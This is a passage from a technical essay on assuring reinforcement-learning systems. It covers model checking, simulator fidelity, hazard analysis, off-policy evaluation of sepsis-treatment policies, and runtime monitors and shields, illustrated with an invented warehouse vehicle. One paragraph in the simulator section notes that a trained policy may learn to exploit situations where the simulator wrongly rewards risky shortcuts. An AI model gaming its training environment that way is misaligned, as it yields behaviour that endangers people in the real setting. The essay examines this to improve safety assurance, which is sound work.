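The verification team also calculated the probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle. Each state records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or at its destination. It also records the vehicle's remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team ran 5,000 trials to estimate how often one state follows another, then used the program PRISM to compute the chance of each outcome.

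A toy version has two states. From open floor, the vehicle reaches its destination on the next step with probability 0.5, moves near the obstacle with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays on open floor. From near the obstacle, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to open floor. Let x and y be the chances of eventually crashing from open floor and from near the obstacle:

x = 0.3x + 0.2y

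y = 0.1 + 0.9x

The solution is x ≈ 0.038 and y ≈ 0.135. A checker solves a much larger set of equations of this kind. Engineers can then identify the states with the highest risk, including some that few trials started from.

The answer is exact for the model, which is itself an estimate. Sampling error alone gives the study's 60.4% a margin of roughly ±1.4 percentage points, so that figure doesn't establish the required 60% either. The model also leaves out the vehicle's heading, so it treats a vehicle driving towards the obstacle like one driving away from it at the same distance. Imrie and colleagues tell teams to check whether such simplifications keep the details that matter.

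Someone also has to check the question put to the model. In the study's definitions, code 2 stands for a collision and code 3 for arrival. Its formulas require

P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 and P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

As printed, the requirements are that at least 60% of missions crash and at most 10% arrive. PRISM would have rejected the vehicle on both counts, so the team probably ran the check with the right codes and printed the wrong ones. A formal method does not protect against this kind of mistake, because it checks whatever property the engineers encode.

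### Simulator fidelity as evidence

Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. That assumption does little harm in a study without a real vehicle, but the makers of the invented vehicle can't rely on it. Their vehicle needs 1.2 metres to brake from top speed, or 1.5 metres if the real floor allows 20% less deceleration than the simulated one. A policy that learned in the simulator to stop exactly half a metre from people would then stop 0.2 metres from them in the warehouse.

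Training can make a simulator's errors more dangerous. If the simulator makes a risky shortcut look safe, the policy gets more reward for taking it, and so it may learn to favor situations where the simulator is wrong. Even a simulator that matches recorded traffic well on average can give wrong results for a policy that drives differently from the recorded drivers.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out what evidence a simulator needs. They work on a digital twin, a simulation tied to data from the real system, of the UK airspace used by aircraft between airports. The air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing it to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The top claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Keane and colleagues don't yet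 assert that this is true, and present their argument as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. It has four parts:

1. The prepared data match the real world.
2. The virtual airspace, including its replays of past flights, matches the data.
3. Predicted flight paths match the replays.
4. The AI controllers receive correct information, and people can assess their performance and plans.

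Each part depends on the one before. For example, radar reports arrive every six seconds, so the twin moves in six-second steps. Replays and predictions share this simplification, so comparing them isolates the error that comes from prediction.

The work also produces a list of known gaps in the twin, which doesn't yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions and treats "this speed or greater" as an exact speed. A policy trained in the twin isn't trained on these instructions, so its safety case can't cover them.

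Real aircraft vary in weight and in how quickly their pilots respond, so the twin generates a spread of possible paths. Keane and colleagues use two measures to compare these paths with real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.158 for descent time. This means that at some elapsed time, the share of aircraft that have finished descending differs by 15.8 percentage points between the twin and reality. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match the other, is 31.8 seconds for descent time.

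The team hasn't set an acceptable limit for either measure. For now, it judges by whether the distributions look alike and whether its own model improves. This is the weakest point in the plan, because the team can't show that accuracy is "sufficient" without a limit. It could base one on the intended use. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends about 1,060 feet in 31.8 seconds, and controllers typically keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. The 31.8 seconds is a distance between whole distributions, not the error for any one flight, but the comparison suggests the difference is worth investigating.

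Keane and colleagues assume that engineers can assure the twin separately from the policies trained in it, but they leave the question open because the two may interact in ways that nobody can predict from either alone. Separate assurance is probably not enough for reinforcement learning. The makers of the invented vehicle could measure its braking on the real floor before training, then measure it again in the places where the trained policy drives the vehicle.

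### Hazard analysis for a policy with no separate parts

Even with better simulation, engineers still have to choose which situations to simulate. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. Analysts draw the system's control structure, work out how each control action could be unsafe and why that might happen, and write requirements to prevent it. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts applied ordinary STPA to a research-stage system that uses reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses.

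Analysts can examine a dose as a distinct control action, but a policy that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no separate "avoid the obstacle" action to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases. They train the policy on the whole mission but evaluate it phase by phase, disturbing the conditions to see when it fails. They then change the policy's training or limit where it may operate, and repeat the analysis.

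They demonstrated this on a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest. Its phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. STPA's four standard questions give these unsafe actions for the obstacle phase, shown beside equivalents for the invented vehicle:

| How an action can be unsafe | Drone avoiding a tree | Invented vehicle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Doesn't avoid the tree | Doesn't brake for a worker |
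| Not wanted | Swerves when nothing is there | Brakes hard with a forklift close behind |
| Badly timed | Turns too late | Brakes after the worker is within 1.8 metres |
| Too short or too weak | Turns too little to keep its distance | Releases the brake while the worker is still crossing |

The drone avoided a single tree in every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres a second. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees in still air, its success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, and conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 metres a second among obstacles that don't vary in size.

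The results don't support that conclusion. The baseline test had 20 runs. If each wind test also had 20, a 95% success rate means one failure, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 22%. Even with 20 successes in still air, the upper bound is 14%. More seriously, in the still-air test where it scored 100%, the drone broke its safety constraint of staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. "Success" meant getting past the tree, although the analysis had listed flying too close as a separate hazard.

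The paper describes retraining the drone with gradually stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but does not give the results. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, an earlier set of slides (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, September 2025), reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The slides also state that the drone kept its minimum distance in the baseline test, but the paper contradicts this.

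The method is more convincing as a way to find hazards than as proof that few remain. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare cases, that experts have to define the phases by hand, and that it identifies conditions associated with failure without fully explaining why. Testing phases separately may also miss hazards, because the obstacle test starts the drone at a fixed distance from the tree, whereas on a real mission it might arrive fast and already turning. Full missions and the handovers between phases need separate tests.

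### A safety case written after the fact

Yuan's junction policy also has a safety case, which Sivakumar (2024) presents in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. It covers the finished policy, which runs on a scale-model car called the Quanser QCar. Both researchers were at York University in Toronto, which is unconnected to the University of York.

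Yuan trained several driving policies in turn. A cautious one learned to cross among cars that hold a constant speed, and an aggressive one learned among cautious drivers. An adaptive policy then learned among a mixture of cautious and aggressive drivers. Yuan tested each of the three 1,000 times in simulation against that mixture:

| Policy | Success | Deadlock | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 94.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
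| Aggressive | 88.4% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive | 96.2% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Sivakumar began with a standard automotive hazard analysis, which produced the goals of preventing collisions with other vehicles and unintended acceleration. The safety case then applies the York method's scoping, requirements and deployment stages. It omits the data, learning and verification stages because the policy already existed, although the data stage is the one that reinforcement learning changes most.

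One requirement is that the adaptive policy "avoids collision with a high success rate of at least 96%". The measured success rate of 96.2% doesn't establish this, since its 95% interval is about 95.0% to 97.4%. Success rate is also the wrong measure, because Yuan counts a crossing as a success only if it avoids both collision and deadlock. Read literally, the requirement would allow a collision in one crossing out of 25. The 0.3% collision rate, with an upper bound of about 0.8%, is much stronger evidence that the policy avoids collisions, and it could have supported a separate limit on them.

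The adaptive policy must also beat an earlier controller by at least two percentage points. Yuan reports 94% to 95% for that controller, so the adaptive policy's margin is between 1.2 and 2.2 points. The comparison is also unreliable because the earlier work involved a simpler encounter between two cars.

Sivakumar cites four demonstrations with four real model cars as evidence that the requirements hold. All the cars crossed safely, but they were running the cautious and aggressive policies, not the adaptive one named in the requirements. Even with the right policy, four successes would give an upper bound of only about 53% on the failure rate. Sivakumar concludes that the York method can serve as a foundation for a finished component's safety case. That seems right for hazards and requirements, but the missing stages would have required someone to check which policy produced each result.

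Yuan's other tests show how much a policy's safety can depend on the people or machines around it. The aggressive policy succeeded in 99.6% of runs against the cautious drivers it had trained with, but in only 83.1% against cars that held a constant speed. The adaptive policy's 96.2% also comes from tests against the two kinds of driver used in its training. SMIRK's developers kept some human figures out of their training images. The invented vehicle's verification team should likewise test its policy among simulated workers and forklift drivers whose behaviour was not used in training.

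## Judging a policy from past records in offline reinforcement learning

A policy can make mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone, but some tasks have no simulator good enough to trust. For example, nobody can yet reliably simulate how a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will respond to each dose of a drug, and doctors can't let a policy try out doses on patients. But hospitals keep records of past treatment, and offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from records like these. The makers of the invented vehicle could do the same with their records of people driving carts.

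The records contain outcomes only for the actions that people took. If every driver stopped at a blind corner, nobody can learn from the records what happens to a cart that keeps going. This affects training, because the policy may come to prefer an action whose results are unknown. It also affects testing, because the team has to use trips driven by someone else to estimate how well the policy would drive, which researchers call off-policy evaluation.

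### Why rare actions look too good

Many methods learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Training moves each value towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum is over every possible action a′, including those that nobody took in s′, so the network has to estimate their values. The maximum selects estimates that are too high, and training passes the error back to earlier states. A fixed record can't correct this error, because the policy never gets to try the overvalued action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that a policy learning by practice would try the action, and the result would reveal the mistake.

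Suppose that the recorded drivers met an oncoming forklift in a narrow aisle 402 times. They stopped 400 times, for an average return of 6, and squeezed past twice, earning 10 each time. If squeezing past really causes a collision one time in five, at a cost of 50, its true value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

Two drivers would both get away with it 64% of the time, and a method that compares averages would then recommend squeezing past.

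*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes learned policies for treating sepsis that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment gets a low value, and the records contain almost no examples of untreated patients for comparison.

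*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that the standard remedies from online training, including more data, reduce this overestimation only slightly. To reduce it further, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes updating values with actions whose estimates are less uncertain.

### Conservative methods

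The simplest remedy is to forbid any action with too few examples. A more flexible one, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a penalty to the training objective:

α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Training to reduce this penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy favours but people rarely took. The number α sets the penalty's strength. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value.

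How far the estimate falls below the true value depends on how unusual the policy's choices are. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the network makes no other errors, the gap in each state grows with

Σ (π(a) − b(a))² / b(a)

where π(a) and b(a) are the probabilities that the new policy and the old one choose action a. If the new policy always chooses an action that the drivers chose with probability b, the sum simplifies to (1 − b)/b. That is 1 for an action they took half the time and 99 for one they took once in a hundred, so a rare action has to look far better than a common one before the policy will choose it.

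This caution can also make the method miss good actions. In the same paper's tests on two simulated movement tasks, conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour in the records grew. The method also can't detect bad habits that the reward doesn't penalise. If the recorded drivers often passed close to people and the reward counted only deliveries, a conservative policy would learn to pass close to people too.

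### Importance sampling and its assumptions

Importance sampling estimates the value of a new policy by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For N runs with returns R₁ to R_N, the estimate is

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

The weight w of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

π(a | s) / b(a | s)

which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose drivers slow down at a certain corner on 80% of trips and the new policy always does. In a one-step problem, each trip on which the driver slowed down would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and the others would count for nothing.

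The estimate is right on average only if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take (coverage) and the analysts know the old policy's probabilities. Hospitals don't record how likely a doctor was to choose each dose, so analysts have to estimate this. If the estimated probability is 5% too low at every step, the weight of a 20-step run is 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8, times its correct value.

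The remaining assumption is that no hidden common cause, or confounder, affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose forklifts approach the corner on 100 of 1,000 trips, and drivers hear them but the logs don't record the sound. The drivers slow down on 90 of those 100 trips and on 90 of the other 900. When a forklift is coming, the chance of a near miss is 5% for a slow cart and 20% for a fast one, and without a forklift it is zero. On average, the logs would then show

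4.5 near misses in 180 slow trips, or 2.5%

2 near misses in 820 fast trips, or 0.24%

Slowing down cuts the danger by three-quarters, yet in the records it looks ten times as dangerous as keeping going. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test can establish that analysts have measured every cause that affects both the action taken and the outcome, so people who know the work have to judge whether they have.

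Even if all three assumptions hold, long runs cause trouble. Suppose the new policy always chooses one action and the drivers made the same choice half the time. The chance that a 20-step run matches throughout is

0.5²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576

or about one in a million. A set of 100,000 recorded runs would contain about 0.1 matches on average. In roughly 91% of such datasets there would be none, and the estimate would be zero. If there were one match with a return of 1, its weight would make the estimate about 10.5, even if no run could earn more than 1. These results average out to the right answer over many datasets, but the team has only one.

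### Comparing the estimators

Other estimators accept some bias in return for steadier results.

| Estimator | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N | Biased towards whichever runs happen to match |
| Model-based | Learns how states follow actions, then runs the new policy in that model | Repeats any error in the model |
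| Doubly robust | Starts from a model's estimate and corrects it with reweighted records | Unreliable if both the model and the action probabilities are wrong, and unsteady if few runs match |

Weighting keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns, so the estimate in the last example couldn't be 10.5. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) avoids the long product by estimating how often the new policy would visit each state at each step. This helps most when different runs pass through the same states.

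Gottesman and colleagues compared these approaches on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. After discounting, the doctors' policy, under which 21% of patients died, had a value of about 30, and a policy that saved everyone would have a value of about 50.

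The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care sooner. Unweighted estimates were outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. Under the weighted doubly robust method, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors' policy. This advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling, where never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients whose records matched that policy were those who received neither treatment, and they were the least ill.

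An analyst who checked the weights would have seen a warning sign. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. These patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

### High-confidence lower bounds

A single estimate doesn't tell a safety engineer how bad the policy might be. A high-confidence lower bound is a number L, calculated from the records, such that

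P(V ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ

V is now the policy's true value and δ is the accepted chance of error. A standard way to get L for returns between 0 and 1 is to subtract this margin from the importance-sampling estimate:

w_max × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For a single decision that the old policy matched half the time, the largest weight w_max is 2. With 100,000 records and δ = 5%, the margin is about 0.008, which is small enough to be useful. For the 20-step problem, w_max is 1,048,576 and the margin is about 4,060. We already know without the data that the value is at least 0, so this bound adds nothing.

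*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives tighter bounds than the main competing methods, but only for single decisions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses approximate bounds for sequences of decisions. In bootstrapping, software draws many new datasets from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies across them. This takes far less data than an exact bound. However, resampling can't produce a collision if none of the recorded runs contains one, so a bootstrap bound may look tight because the records omit the dangerous cases.

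### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained on records from a Boston hospital. The team used 17,083 admissions, held back a fifth for validation, and sorted each four-hour period into one of 750 patient states. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound. About 25 of 500 such bounds can be expected to be too high, and picking the highest makes it more likely that the chosen bound is one of them, so the team ran its final test on 79,073 admissions from a second American database.

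On that database, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. Ignoring discounting, the AI Clinician's value means that about 8% of patients die. Actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that the policy would halve deaths from sepsis, although Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that new treatments had repeatedly failed to reduce mortality.

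They also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had already shown that this kind of evidence can mislead. They found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the patients whose doses differ most from the recommendations may just be the sickest.

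Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' policy in most of the original study's 500 models. They argued that importance sampling largely ignores patients for whom the AI Clinician disagreed with the doctors, so the policy isn't evaluated on the hardest cases. They also objected to the four-hour periods, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after treatment within one period. The record then shows normal pressure and a large dose, and a policy might learn from it to give the drug to patients who don't need it. In their own reconstruction, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient through several hours of low blood pressure.

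The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They noted that the reconstruction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They said the no-drug policy scored well because weighting leaves only the healthiest patients to evaluate it, whereas the AI Clinician often recommends drugs. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the AI Clinician's preferred action more than 5% of the time. The developers' model also predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%.

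The reply answers the criticism of the reconstruction better than the criticism of the evaluation. A 5% share may be enough to estimate what follows one action, but a run of 14 such actions would almost never match. Predicting mortality under the doctors' policy doesn't test the model's predictions for a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues did agree that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing.

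### Safety constraints from York

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) at the University of York started from hazards instead of an estimate of the policy's value. They took another published sepsis policy, trained on the same Boston database, and asked how its advice could harm patients. One hazard was a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. They defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive periods, and counted the test patients who had at least one.

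| Policy | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

Jia and colleagues produced the modified policy by adding the change from the previous dose to the patient's state and penalising large jumps during training. They conclude that it meets their requirement to be "close to clinician practice". That is generous, since the policy's rate is still nearly three times the doctors' and the requirement sets no numerical limit. The count is still good evidence, because it doesn't depend on guessing whether a patient would have survived.

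Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied this approach to the AI Clinician itself, using four unsafe choices:

| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Share of such cases in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
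| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Over 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. After the team added a 30-point penalty for each unsafe choice and retrained the policy, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. Some of the doctors' choices counted as unsafe may have been right for reasons missing from the records, such as a brain haemorrhage that called for high blood pressure. The team made these counts on the training data, which covered only conditions that patients reached under the doctors' care. A policy that chose the treatments itself might bring patients into other conditions.

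The estimated values are harder to believe. Festor and colleagues report 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the modified one and 0 for the doctors. If they kept the original scale of −100 to 100, 99.5 means almost nobody dies and 0 means about half the doctors' patients die, but in the 2018 study's Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. The evidence that the modified policy makes fewer unsafe recommendations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it saves lives.

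### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a second vasopressor usually given after norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, reports that the learned policy would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examines the study, which covered more than 14,000 patients, including those in three external validation datasets, and projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19% (95% interval 9% to 27%).

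The study's E-value shows how easily a hidden cause could explain this result. For a risk ratio r above 1, it is

E = r + √(r(r − 1))

An odds ratio of 0.81 converts to r ≈ 1.11, using the usual square root for common outcomes, so E is about 1.46. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of treatment and the chance of survival by 46% could account for the whole projected benefit. Murray and colleagues list several plausible unrecorded factors, including the choice of antibiotics and whether the source of infection was successfully controlled. They add that randomised trials of similar drugs show a much smaller and uncertain benefit, with a relative risk of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

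They also question the reward, which subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine. Without discounting, twenty reductions would offset a death. OVISS did not test its policy on new patients as they were treated, and Murray and colleagues argue that off-policy evaluation cannot replace such a test.

A randomised trial called VASSPR can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps patients with septic shock. Its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, assigns each hospital to switch between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. The trial doesn't test the OVISS policy, which chooses a start time for each patient.

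Policies trained with newer methods are still hard to evaluate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) again relies on past records because its researchers cannot test the policy on live patients. One of its measures is how often the policy agrees with doctors. This can reveal strange recommendations, but a policy that copied the doctors would score 100% without improving anyone's treatment.

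### What a safety case needs

A safety case for a policy learned from records should begin by explaining where the records came from. For the invented vehicle, the team needs to know who drove, in which warehouses, with what brakes and loads, and what the drivers could see or hear that the logs omit. It also needs to know which trips someone removed. If the operator deleted trips that ended in damage, the policy would have no records of damaging collisions to learn from. Cleaning the data can also be a large job. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in their second database.

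The team should then draw up a coverage map, which counts the recorded actions in each kind of situation. Here is part of an invented one:

| Situation | Stopped | Slowed down | Kept going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 310 | 5,200 | 48,000 |
| Person within 4 metres | 6,100 | 900 | 12 |
| Forklift approaching in a narrow aisle | 400 | 35 | 2 |

Even if none of the 12 drivers who kept going near a person hit anyone, the zero-failure upper bound on the collision rate is 22%. For the two who squeezed past a forklift, it is 78%. The makers should bar the policy from taking these actions or find evidence elsewhere that they are safe. The map should also give the number of whole trips that match the policy's choices, because high counts for single actions are not enough.

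Several estimators should agree on the policy's value, and the team should report the weights behind each one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome can bias all of them in the same direction. The team should also check whether the policy itself is stable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

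Only a trial can show what happens when the policy acts. Before any clinical trial, Jia and colleagues recommend a silent stage in which the system runs but nobody uses its output. Next, people can see the advice while keeping control of the decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing. In Jia and colleagues' design, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, so that a later study can measure how often the advice changes the doctor's mind.

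The makers of the invented vehicle could follow the same order. The policy would first run silently while people drove, then suggest a speed to the driver, and then control an empty cart at walking pace or slower with someone ready to stop it. Before each stage, the makers would write down which results would end the trial. If the policy passed, they could randomly assign ordinary trips to the policy or a human driver and compare their near misses without estimating anyone's action probabilities.

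## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

In the trials planned for the invented cart, a person stands ready to stop it. In service, a runtime monitor can do that job. It checks the vehicle's state and, when necessary, hands control to a fallback controller, which is simpler and which engineers have assured separately. This is called runtime assurance, and it already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as its main example of how engineers could also supervise learned controllers.

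### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.
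5. The learned controller gets control back when a stated condition is met, such as a clear path ahead. In some designs it never does.

The third step depends on the set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) first defines admissible states as those that break no safety limit. The recoverable set R is a part of the admissible set with this property under the fallback controller:

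if x(0) is in R, then x(t) is in R at every later time t

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time to avoid the wall. A system that starts in a recoverable state and only takes actions that keep it in one never has an accident, however the learned controller chooses its actions.

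Engineers can calculate R in advance for a simple machine. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely, as Auto GCAS does with its roll and pull-up. The design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes all the states a vehicle could reach in a short time, and switches to the fallback controller if they overlap an obstacle or the states another vehicle could reach.

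### When the invented vehicle has to brake

Suppose the makers want a faster version of the invented vehicle, with a top speed of 2 metres a second. Its fallback controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the monitor's decision. From top speed, the vehicle needs

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres

With the half-metre gap, a state with a person standing d metres ahead is recoverable at speed v if

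d ≥ 0.3v + v²/2 + 0.5

which is 3.1 metres at top speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch as soon as the distance falls below 3.3 metres. The camera detects people from 4 metres, which leaves 0.7 metres, or about a third of a second, for the detector to report the person.

### Shielding before and after the choice of action

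In reinforcement learning, a shield is a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each state, and offers two ways to apply the result.

A shield placed before action selection removes unsafe actions from the list the policy chooses from. If a vehicle is moving at 1 metre a second and a worker is standing 3 metres ahead, the policy can stop the vehicle or keep it at the same speed, but can't speed it up to 2 metres a second. The learning algorithm must be able to work with a restricted list.

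A shield placed after action selection replaces the policy's chosen action if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but it can bias training because the results that follow come from the replacement, not the chosen action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may force the system into safe but poor behaviour.

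A shield that allows a small calculated risk does not rule out accidents, and the calculation is only as accurate as the model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software estimates the model from experience and, by default, updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early in training, such a shield may allow dangerous actions because there is little data about them.

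### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if every safe state satisfies

max over u of [∇h(x) · f(x, u)] ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is a control the machine can apply, and f(x, u) describes how the state then changes. The expression in brackets is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin h may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but must not shrink once it reaches zero. Among the controls that meet this condition, a safety filter applies the one closest to the policy's choice.

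For the invented vehicle and a standing person, the engineers could use h = d − 0.5 − v²/2. If u is the acceleration, between −1 and 1, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + u). Choosing α(h) = h gives

u ≤ h/v − 1

| Distance to the person at 2 m/s | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 metres | 2 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 3.5 metres | 1 | −0.5 (half braking) |
| 2.5 metres | 0 | −1 (full braking) |

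Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a permitted action. The example omits the 0.3-second delay, which would require the filter to act at least 0.6 metres sooner.

Sources disagree about whether barrier filters or Simplex designs behave better. Hobbs and colleagues find barrier filters smoother than Simplex, which can switch rapidly between two controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters introduce chattering and that Simplex's weakness is excessive caution when engineers underestimate the recoverable set.

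### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees are proofs about a model. The invented vehicle shows what happens if the fallback takes over exactly 3.1 metres from a person, at 2 metres a second, and one assumption is wrong:

| Assumption | What happens instead | Gap when the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model of the brakes | They are 20% weaker | None |
| Accurate sensing | The person is 0.2 metres closer than measured | 0.3 metres |
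| Known delay | The brakes respond after 0.5 seconds | 0.1 metres |
| Bounded disturbance: the person stands still | The person walks towards the vehicle at 1.4 m/s | They meet before it stops |

The last row is the most serious case. Stopping takes 2.3 seconds, in which the worker covers 3.2 metres, so the vehicle would have to react from 6.3 metres away, but the camera's range is only 4 metres. If the vehicle were travelling at 1 metre a second, it would have to react from 3.1 metres away, which is within range. A lower speed limit would therefore improve safety here more than a better monitor.

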